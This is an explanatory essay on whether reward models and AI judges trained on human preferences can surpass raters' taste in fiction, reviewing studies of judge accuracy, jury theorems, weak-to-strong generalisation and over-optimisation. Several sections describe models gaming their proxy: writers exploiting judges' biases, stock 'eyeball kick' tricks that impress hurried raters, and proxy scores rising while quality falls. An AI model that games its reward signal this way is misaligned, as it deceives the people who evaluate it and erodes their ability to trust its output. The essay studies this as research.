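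| Share of taste in common (s) | How often two readers agree on a pair | Drafts she would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 67% | about 190 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 5 or 6 |

If readers share most of their taste, a good panel serves everyone fairly well. If they share only a tenth of it, a reader who looks through half a dozen drafts does about as well as a company that searches 10,000 for her. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, which would put them near the bottom of the table, but careless reading produces the same figure. To tell different tastes from careless reading, a developer could show each rater some pairs twice, provided it keeps a record of who chose what. Raters who repeat their own choices but differ from one another have different tastes, while those who contradict themselves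 are adding noise.

Personalised reward models try to learn each user's taste without collecting thousands of votes from each one. A common design gives user u the score

r_u(y) = w_u1 · f_1(y) + w_u2 · f_2(y) + … + w_uk · f_k(y)

Each f is a scoring function learned from many people's choices, and the weights w belong to the user. One function might reward brevity and another a gloomy mood. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, so each comparison the user makes is evidence about her weights. Since there are only a few weights to estimate, she doesn't have to make many comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used about ten responses per user. People preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

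That test used a chatbot's answers, and fiction may be harder. The scoring functions come from other people's choices, so a reader whose taste they don't cover gets only the closest mixture of them. If one of the five novelists loves a kind of strange story that nobody else in the data cares about, no choice of weights will capture that taste.

In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern reports from his own use of models that combining intensive search with personalisation seems critical to getting from mediocre to good output. He also speculates that models already tailor their output to him because they were trained on so much of his writing, but few users have published enough for that to happen.

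Personalisation may also hold users at their present taste. Hume thought some differences in taste were blameless, and observed that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. This supports Gwern up to a point, since even true judges may have different favourites. But a model fitted to the reader at twenty would keep supplying Ovid, and if it also wrote most of what she read, she would have fewer chances to develop a taste for Tacitus. Similarly, a personal reward model for someone who didn't notice the missing boat in Story B would give such details no weight, and she would have fewer chances to learn to notice them.

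An expert panel could therefore serve a reader's later self better than her own votes do. Suppose her present choices correlate at 0.4 with what she would value after ten more years of reading, and the panel's choices correlate at 0.5. Selecting drafts by the panel's taste would then give her more of what she will eventually admire, but less of what she enjoys now. A developer could estimate the first correlation by asking users to rate the same stories again years later, and could train on those later ratings. But the data would take years to collect, and meanwhile users would decide whether to keep paying based on how much they liked today's stories.

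## The reply that AI judges can supply the taste

Good human raters are scarce and get tired. An AI judge has neither problem. It can read the hundredth draft of the lighthouse story as carefully as the first, and check each one against a page of criteria. It has also learned from more fiction and literary criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime. If this gives it better taste than the human raters, a model trained on its verdicts could also exceed their taste.

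### How developers build a judge

The simplest judge is an ordinary chatbot with a prompt. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a typical prompt. The judge gets a writing task and two replies, and has to pick the one that "better fulfills the instruction", answering only A or B. The prompt doesn't mention plot, style or originality, so the judge relies on whatever it has already learned about good replies.

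The verdict can also depend on which reply comes first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that when models chose between proposals for AI safety research, swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability that one was better by 25 percentage points. Careful developers therefore ask twice, once in each order, and average the two answers or drop the pair if the answers conflict.

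A developer who wants more control over the standard can write it down as a rubric. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of writing preferences from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, had human annotators score texts from 0 to 3. A text gets 3 for real creativity and style, 2 if it is well structured but predictable, 1 if it follows a template, and 0 if it is badly flawed or off topic. If an AI judge used the same scale, competent, inoffensive work could never score above 2, however many people liked it. This would directly answer the complaint about pooled approval, but the judge would still have to recognise which writing is predictable.

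The most elaborate judges learn from people's choices and write out an analysis before each verdict. Li and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. Because the screenwriters' labels came without reasons, the researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, once in each order. They kept about 1,400 of the 4,000 pairs, where both of Gemini's verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained the judge to reproduce Gemini's analyses. In the second stage, the judge wrote several analyses of each new pair and received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. This raised the largest judge's agreement with screenwriters from 63% to 68%. A conventional reward model of the same size, which outputs only a score, agreed with them 54% of the time.

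This judge's reasons are therefore modelled on Gemini's, not the screenwriters'. If a screenwriter chose Story B because of the missing boat, and Gemini chose it for its atmosphere, the reason recorded in the training data would be the atmosphere.

### Where the judge's standard comes from

An AI judge's standard can come from its pretraining text, from people's choices, or from principles its developers wrote down. Most judges mix these.

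Training an AI judge on a panel's choices is the least promising way to exceed the panel's taste. The judge can correct for individual members' lapses, and under some conditions a model's judgments are better than the labels it was trained on, but the training doesn't reward it for disagreeing with the panel.

Written principles can hold a model to a standard that raters don't apply. A rubric might tell the judge to look for small details that change the meaning of earlier scenes, and a judge that did so might notice the missing boat that four raters had overlooked. This works only to the extent that developers can put their taste into words and the judge follows the rubric. *TASTE* gave researchers and models the same rubric, which said not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Baig and colleagues found that when two proposals answered the same question,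 the models' written justifications still depended on this 42% of the time.

Pretraining text seems the most promising source of taste for an AI judge. It includes reviews, interviews and essays by many of the people Hume might have counted as true judges. In one version of the lighthouse example, Story B follows the cadence of a form of lament that none of the five raters knows. A language model may have learned from both the laments and the scholars who explain them. But the same text probably contains far more casual praise than expert criticism, and a model that can describe what critics admire won't necessarily apply their standard when asked to choose the better reply. Later training could also change the judge's taste, though Nik Khah and Bahreini found that in small models it hardly strengthened any preference for predictable prose.

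### How often AI judges agree with people

*Beyond Correctness* tests whether judges can recognise better writing without relying on obvious errors or length. Twenty language models wrote responses in 51 categories, from poems to advertising copy. An automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The two responses in each pair don't differ greatly in length, their scores differ by at least one point, and at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better.

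Reward models that output only a score picked the annotators' choice 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Score-only reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

People disagree more about style than about facts, so part of that drop isn't due to the judges. If one of three annotators dissented on a pair, a fourth might well have dissented too, so even an excellent judge would probably fall short of 95%. One reward model also did better than the average, getting 62.6% of the English pairs right.

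*Beyond Correctness* reports 81.8% for judges that reason before their verdict, but that figure comes from one model on the English pairs. The same model scored 73% in Chinese, and two similar judges built on other base models scored between 50% and 63%. The results for single genres are even less reliable. Scores on Chinese poetry range from 18% to 90%, and nearly all are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that each is based on about eleven pairs.

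LitBench seems to contradict this, because it found that reasoning made judges less accurate. It collects pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as better, after filtering for vote margin, posting time and length. LitBench's reasoning judges learned to reason by imitation, which may explain the difference. Raychev and colleagues compared several training methods on a judge with 4 billion parameters, using LitBench's stories with labels from a larger model. Without training, the judge matched 60% of the labels. Training it to imitate a bigger model's reasoning raised this to only 65%, but rewarding it for correct verdicts raised it to 83%.

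Xia and colleagues made their test harder by asking judges to find the preferred story among four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the most accurate existing judge, at 66%, and several reward models did worse than guessing. A judge that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs reached 75%.

### Judging research ideas

For *TASTE*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they matched 49% of the time overall and 68% of the time for judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher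 had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the models, at 60%. Almost all the others scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But luck is unlikely to explain why so many strong models fell so far short of 77%.

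The score also depends on how the researchers use the model. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 46% without the rubric and 48% with the rubric but little reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

Approval-based training consists entirely of comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a judge's accuracy on pairs that answer the same question matters more for training than its overall score. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since its overall score was 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, though 18 pairs are very few. Hiding the question from the models improved their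 accuracy on these same-question pairs by 17 points, so a developer may be able to fix some of this weakness with little effort.

The table compares the best judges on each test.

| Test | What the judge must predict | Guessing | Best prompted judge | Best trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | screenwriters' choice between two stories | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| *Beyond Correctness* (English) | annotators' choice between two texts | 50% | 69% | 82% |
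| Xia and colleagues | the preferred story of four | 25% | 66% | 75% |
| Baig and colleagues | researchers' choice between two proposals | 50% | 60% | none |

All these tests count disagreement with the human annotators as error, so a judge with better taste would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. For research ideas, a developer could avoid this by carrying out the proposals and scoring the judges against the results.

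*IdeaTaste* (2026) looked at the ideas that models choose to pursue. It gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers in the area published in 2026. The agents often found the directions that the researchers took, but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. Any opportunities that the models found and people had missed should be among these proposals, though the experts could have missed them too.

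### When a more accurate judge trains a worse writer

A judge that agrees with people on a fixed set of pairs may still give poor results when used to train another model. Raychev and colleagues studied this with Qwen3 models. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from LitBench. On 1,000 other pairs, it picked the story with more Reddit votes 79% of the time. The rest of the study used this judge as the reference.

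The reference judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs, and smaller judges learned to match its labels. At each of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, one judge learned to answer A or B directly and another learned to reason first. These small judges were then used to train writers. A writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The writer then produced new stories, and the cycle continued for about 460 steps.

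The reference judge compared the writers' stories throughout, and Raychev and colleagues turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley–Terry scale in different units, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference more often on the fixed pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the judge that answered directly reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, enough for the reference to prefer that writer's stories about 67% of the time.

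In one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a writer of the same size. The reference's rating of the writer reached 803 at step 320 but fell to 501 by step 460, so the reference would have picked the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. The small judge's rating of the writer was still rising, and it implied that the later version's stories would win about 72% of the time. This kind of judge had agreed with the reference on 83% of the fixed pairs.

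Raychev and colleagues also stopped training one reasoning judge early, when it matched 79.2% of the labels. That version trained a better writer than the later version, which matched 82.3%.

Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects. Suppose each gets 20 pairs in 100 wrong. If the first judge errs at random, its mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of stories. If the second errs whenever a story ends in a reconciliation, the writer will learn to end every story that way. The fixed pairs were also stories people had posted on Reddit, while the judge had to compare a model's stories, which kept changing during training. Raychev and colleagues consider explanations of this kind but didn't have the data to test them.

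In these results, "better" and "worse" refer to ratings by the reference, a model trained on Reddit votes. No human reader checked the trained writers' stories. The more successful judges may share the reference's biases, since they belong to the same model family and also answer without reasoning. When a different Qwen model compared stories from the two kinds of writer, it chose the one from the writer trained with direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 pairs, which is close to half. Each setting also had only one training run, and the failing writer's rating dropped by 76 points in the last ten steps.

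The study is therefore weak evidence that judges shouldn't reason, and stronger evidence that two judges can agree on most fixed pairs but reach opposite conclusions about whether a writer is improving. It also doesn't show that the judge's quality is unimportant, since a writer with 4 billion parameters reached its highest rating with the largest direct-answer judge, which had 14 billion.

### Story writers trained on AI verdicts

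Li and colleagues did ask people to read the results. Their writing model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra pretraining on stories. They first trained it to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each paired with an outline and character profiles. The model then wrote several continuations for each outline. They picked one of these at random as a reference, and their reasoning judge gave each of the others +1 if it was better than the reference and −1 if it was worse.

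Human annotators then compared the writer's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred the writer's stories to those of the same model before this last stage 72% of the time and preferred the earlier version's 18% of the time, with the rest tied. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the writer won 59% of the time and lost 25%. The comparison with the earlier version is better evidence for the judge, because Gemini hadn't had the same preparation in fiction.

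Li and colleagues also repeated the training with the conventional reward model, which agreed with screenwriters only 54% of the time. Human annotators preferred the writer trained by the reasoning judge in 63% of comparisons, so in this case the more accurate judge did train the better writer. But the two judges' accuracy differed by 14 points, much more than the gap between 79.2% and 82.3%. Accuracy on fixed pairs seems good enough to tell a bad judge from a decent one, but not to choose between two decent ones.

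Other experiments support the same conclusion. Motwani and colleagues found that even a small model, with a copy of itself as judge, could learn to write stories that professional annotators preferred. Xia and colleagues used their trained judge to choose among 16 stories that people had already ranked, and repeated this for about 100 premises. When they compared its choices with those of other reward models, people had ranked the judge's choice lower in less than 30% of cases.

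AI judges can therefore improve fiction by human standards, even with few or no human labels. But the annotators recognised the improvement, so these results don't show that the judges have better taste than the annotators. Li and colleagues' test also rewarded sticking to an outline that the writer received in advance, which leaves less room for the kind of invention that divides readers.

### Shared blind spots

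A panel of people has one advantage over an AI judge, which is that its members make different mistakes. If several judges' errors each have variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation c, the error of their average has variance

σ² · [c + (1 − c)/n]

where n is the number of judges. Five people whose errors are unrelated cut the variance to a fifth. Five AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 cut it only to about two-thirds, and a thousand of them couldn't get it below 0.6. Asking the same judge again helps even less if it has a settled bias. Raychev and colleagues found that taking the majority of 16 verdicts from one reasoning judge improved its accuracy only modestly.

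Some methods of gathering labels make this worse. Li and colleagues, for example, added AI-labelled pairs to the screenwriters' choices, but only pairs on which every model gave the same verdict in both orders. If the models all overrate tidy endings, this rule keeps the pairs that reflect that bias and discards those on which a model differed. Their paper is also inconsistent about how much of the training data came from people, so it is hard to tell how much the screenwriters' taste shaped the result.

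AI judges may also favour AI prose. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges were much worse at identifying the preferred story when a person had written it and models had written the alternatives. A model trained by such a judge would get little reward for writing more like a person. The judges could be biased towards familiar text, or they could have learned what the public likes, since ordinary readers in several experiments rated AI stories above human ones.

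The judge that Xia and colleagues trained did better on these comparisons. But for about 30,000 of its training pairs, they matched a human story with a deliberately flawed AI rewrite and always labeled the human story as better. They checked that assumption on 20 samples. The judge may have learned to reward what people do well in fiction, or it may partly have learned to detect human authorship, which would replace the old bias with a new one.

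Like a person, an AI judge that compares stories in pairs misses how alike the whole set is, although it could easily read a hundred stories together. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

A developer could test more directly whether a judge has better taste than its raters by collecting the pairs on which they disagree, showing the raters the judge's reasons, and having them reread both stories. Raters who had overlooked the boat might change their minds about Story B once the judge pointed it out, and they could then confirm that the judge had exceeded them. But a fluent argument might also persuade them to choose the wrong story. To guard against that, the developer could have the judge argue for the opposite verdict with a second group of raters, and count only the pairs where both groups chose the same story.

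## Whether a model can judge better than the labels it learned from

A model that learns only from raters' choices can judge better than the raters did. It can average out their random mistakes, and it can draw on its pretraining. If the model has already learned roughly what makes a story good, it only needs the raters' choices to identify that as what they want it to judge. This prior knowledge might also correct some mistakes that most raters share, which averaging can't do, but the evidence that it does is weakest for human preferences.

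### Cancelling random mistakes

The classic argument for averaging is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, and that the voters' mistakes are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If n is odd, the probability that a majority of n voters is right is

sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

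where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that when p is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. When p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
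| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A reward model that learned the majority verdict of 25 raters, each right 60% of the time, would judge much better than any of them. But suppose raters tend to mistake strangeness for incompetence, and pick the better of two stories only 40% of the time when it is the unusual one. The majority would then be right on only 15% of those pairs.

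A company might not notice this, because its overall accuracy still improves as it adds raters. Suppose a fifth of its pairs are unusual. A single rater is right 56% of the time overall, and a panel of 25 is right 71% of the time. With more raters, accuracy approaches 80%, as the majority becomes right about every ordinary pair and wrong about every unusual one. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, argue that real groups generally behave like this, becoming more reliable as they grow but not infallible, because some questions mislead most people.

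Keeping raters apart doesn't make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts and working conditions, which push their votes in the same direction. Raters of stories often have the same instructions and pay per comparison, and many will have grown up reading similar books.

The argument against pooled approval and the argument for averaging are thus about the same operation. In both, a panel splits 60–40 and the model treats the majority's choice as nearly certain. This is an improvement if the 40% were careless and a loss if they saw something the others missed.

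Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one answer is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss critics who deny that votes about values or preferences have a correct answer. If the better story is defined as the one most readers would pick, a randomly chosen reader is right more than half the time by definition, and a large enough panel will almost always pick the correct story, but "correct" then only means more popular.

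### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can cancel out errors in its training data without anyone counting votes. They trained small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess, one using only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in each record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or any reward for winning. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine.

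The results depended on temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely token. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not play above its cap.

Suppose three players each find the best move half the time and otherwise make a blunder, always the same one, and different from the others'. A model that copies them faithfully also plays the best move half the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that in their setting a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best of the players, because its results are an average of theirs. But the model gives the best move a probability of 50% and each blunder only about 17%, so at a low temperature, which favours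 the most probable move, it plays the best move nearly every time.

The gain came largely from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

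The players' mistakes also have to differ. In positions that came up often, players in the dataset capped at 1500 chose from a narrower range of moves than players in the datasets with lower caps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model failed. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. If they are right, better players have already stopped making most of the mistakes that averaging could remove. They also caution that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

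A reward model does something similar when it picks the higher-scoring of two stories, and so does approval-based training with a small β. This helps in chess because players tend to agree on good moves but make different mistakes. In fiction the reverse may be true. Many weak writers choose the same ending, while good endings differ, so the most likely continuation is often a cliché.

Judging fiction resembles chess more than writing fiction does, because a rater has only two stories to choose between. If a tired rater picks at random, other raters' votes will usually correct the mistake, but they won't correct a dislike of unfamiliar forms that most of the panel shares.

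### Asking raters what others will choose

A majority can outvote people who know the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer in some of these cases. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

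Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the true answer is no, and 90% would say yes if the true answer were yes. People who know these percentages, but are unsure of the answer, will predict that between 60% and 90% of people say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is more popular than they predicted, and it is correct.

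Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions can have different correct answers but identical votes and confidence levels. Across 490 questions on several subjects, their method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

In one of their tests, art professionals and laypeople guessed which of four price bands each of 90 twentieth-century artworks belonged to, and predicted how many others would price it above $30,000. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the correct side of $30,000, but the professionals' majority was right only 10% of the time. This fits Condorcet's theorem, which predicts that a majority will do worse than its members when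 each is more likely to be wrong than right. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts this approach with treating disagreement as noise. He thinks some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. The lighthouse panel's evidence may be divided this way. Suppose a larger panel also split four to one, and the minority chose Story B because they noticed that no boat had called all winter. They would expect most readers to miss that detail, while the majority would expect nearly everyone to choose Story A. If the panel predicted, on average, that 10% would choose B, and 20% did, B would be the surprisingly popular choice.

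The same numbers could arise without any hidden knowledge. For example, a fifth of readers might love stories that break off in the middle of a letter, while the rest don't realise how common this taste is. The method would then favour B because readers had misjudged one another's tastes, which doesn't make B better. The art test used market prices to judge who was right, but prices also reflect what buyers approved of. The method also needs at least one rater to have noticed the boat, because otherwise no way of counting the answers would reveal it.

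*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single answers to rankings, which are closer to what a reward model needs. Developers don't appear to have used it to train reward models. Doing so would require collecting many votes on each pair and asking every rater an extra question. Some developers now do the reverse and discard pairs without a clear verdict, as happened with HPSv3's annotated data.

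### Labels as pointers to what a model already knows

If pretraining has already taught a model what a good story is, and the labels only point to that knowledge, a few mistaken labels might do little harm. Someone who knows a city well can similarly follow directions that contain a wrong street name.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using small models in place of human raters. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. If the student performs better than the small model that supervised it, that is weak-to-strong generalisation. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct labels, and treated its performance as a ceiling. Their measure of success was

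share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Effect of the best remedies |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | often above 50% for the largest students | from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
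| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | clear gains from passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | 30–40%, but only with help from correct labels |

The remedy for the language tasks was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For preferences, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot answers, without telling it which ones people had preferred. This raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. To reach 30–40%, they also had to stop training when the student's accuracy peaked. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell as it began to copy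 the supervisor's mistakes. They used correct labels to find the peak, which they acknowledge is cheating.

Predicting preferences is the task most like judging stories, and it had the worst results. Its "correct" labels were also people's choices, so a student that closed the whole gap would have matched a model trained directly on those choices. That would have meant recovering human taste from a poor copy of it. The experiment couldn't show whether a model can correct mistakes in the human choices.

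Human mistakes may also be harder for a model to escape. A model trained on the lighthouse company's data could learn to predict which story is better or which story a hurried reader will pick. The second prediction fits all the labels, including the mistaken ones, so with enough data and training the model should settle on it. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people will think, and so may copy human errors more easily than a small model's.

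Pretraining can also give a model the same biases as its raters. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models often choose a famous wrong answer over a less famous correct one. For example, when the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, whose Wikipedia page gets more views. The crowd made a similar mistake about Philadelphia. A model with the same weakness in judging fiction might overrate familiar plots before any rater had encouraged it to.

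*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more hopeful theoretical result. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the supervisor's quality and the training objective are the main limits on the student, and advises against training for too long. With stories, a developer can't look up the answers to check that the assumptions hold, so a disagreement between the model and its raters might mean that the model has avoided their mistakes or that it has made new ones.

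### Changing the dataset

If a student model has learned what makes an answer good, it should still do well when the prompts and raters change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, a small reward model learned from the original labels, then labelled more pairs from it to train an 8-billion-parameter student. The researchers tested the student on that dataset and on the two others in the same category.

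One student model learned from labels on HelpSteer3, a successor to the HelpSteer data. It picked the preferred answer in 76% of HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, where guessing would get 50%. A model of the same size trained on Anthropic's labels got 73%.

Still, with plain training, students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on a new dataset. On average, they scored 6.4 percentage points below a strong model trained on the new dataset's own labels, compared with a gap of 1.0 point on the dataset they had learned from. Most of the 6.4-point gap had little to do with weak supervision, because strong models trained on the first dataset's original labels also fell 5.2 points short on the new one.

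Le and colleagues propose a remedy called ANCHOR, which penalises a student when its internal representations of the answers drift far from those of the pretrained model. It resembles the penalty that keeps a trained model's output near its reference model's, but acts on the representations instead. On new datasets, it cut the average shortfall from 6.4 points to 5.5, and the part caused by weak labels from about 1.2 points to 0.2. The student trained on HelpSteer3 improved from 54% to 61% on Anthropic's pairs. These results support the idea that pretraining supplies useful knowledge that training on labels can damage. But the remedy didn't always work, and one student still did worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

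The remaining 5.2 points are harder to interpret. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer lengths and judges. People chose between the answers in Anthropic's data, for example, while the labels in another dataset came from GPT-4's ratings. The students may have failed to learn a general idea of helpfulness, or the judges may have had different ideas of it. A model trained on general readers' choices would probably also do badly at predicting the choices of readers with MFA training, even if it had learned the general readers' taste perfectly.

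### Working without an answer key

Mathematics shows how much easier the problem is when a program can check answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, took a small model that had already been through training with rewards for correct answers. They then used the change in that model to train a stronger one, giving each output y the reward

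log p_after(y) − log p_before(y)

where the two probabilities come from the small model after and before its training. According to the formula for the best trained model, this difference equals the original reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It therefore carries over what the small model learned from being rewarded, without its other limitations.

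The small model scored 51% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the stronger one 57%. Training the stronger model to copy the small one lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the difference raised its score to 63%.

A company could do the same with a small model trained on raters' votes for stories. The difference in probabilities would transfer the raters' preferences, including their preference for Story A. The method would remove the small model's clumsy writing but keep the raters' blind spots.

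In matters of taste, averaging should make a reward model more reliable than any one of its raters where their mistakes are mostly random, but there is no reason to expect averaging to correct a prejudice that most of them share. Weak-to-strong generalisation might correct such a prejudice, but none of these experiments tested it on fiction or on mistakes in people's own preferences.

A developer could run such a test by paying some raters to reread a few hundred pairs slowly and discuss them. If a model trained only on hurried first choices predicted these considered verdicts better than the hurried majority did, it would have learned to judge better than its labels. The developer could also use some of the considered verdicts to decide when to stop training, and keep the rest for the test. Choosing when to stop this way would be legitimate here, whereas for Burns and colleagues it was cheating.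 But the careful readers would still set the standard. If they disliked strange stories just as much on a second reading, a model that had learned to rate those stories lower would still pass.

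## What happens when training outruns the raters' discernment

The best-of-n formula assumes that the judge stays equally discerning as the drafts improve, but critics of approval-based training doubt this. A rater who can tell a decent story from a bad one may be unable to tell a good story from one full of tricks that impress at a glance. A model trained hard enough on that rater's choices would learn the tricks, and might write stories the rater would dislike on a second reading.

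### Tricks that work at a glance

The blogger nostalgebraist described such tricks in *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a 2025 essay about fiction by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model trained to write stories. The essay uses Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that grabs the reader at once. Both models used eyeball kicks constantly, often by joining something abstract to something physical. In one story, a jar of laughter shatters and the laughter pools on the floorboards. In another, a woman finds her shadow coiled under the kitchen table. Another critic, Coagulopath, could recognise R1's style after about ten samples, and thought it almost pointless to ask for a new story because the same material came back.

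In May 2026, Scott Alexander used this essay as the basis for a theory of taste on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a writer with limited ability, under strong pressure to impress, will find easy tricks that work on untrained readers. A model needs only a few dozen resonant words, such as "echo" and "whisper", and a recipe for combining them. He sees the same process in an essay by a Kenyan writer, whose teachers told pupils to open exam compositions with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked", because examiners rewarded it. For Alexander, bad taste is the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first but people with long exposure find irritating.

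His examples include two different faults. A sentence he made up, about lips that are the echo of a "granite conundrum", sounds literary at first but means nothing. A rater who read more slowly would catch this. He faults a model's line about protagonists "cut from whole cloth" only because similar lines turn up every three sentences. A rater may need to have read a lot of the model's work to be bothered by the repetition.

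The claim that raters' approval caused either fault is partly conjecture. Alexander says only that both models were "likely" trained through RLHF, with minimally trained raters. DeepSeek is better known for training R1 on problems with checkable answers, so approval may explain only part of the model's style.

### A rising score and falling quality

Over-optimisation means training so hard on a stand-in for quality that the stand-in's score rises while quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured this at OpenAI in 2022. Testing it on people would have required too many human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, peaked and then fell.

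Let d stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the large model's score well:

best-of-n sampling: gain = a√d − b·d

reinforcement learning: gain = √d · (a − b · log √d)

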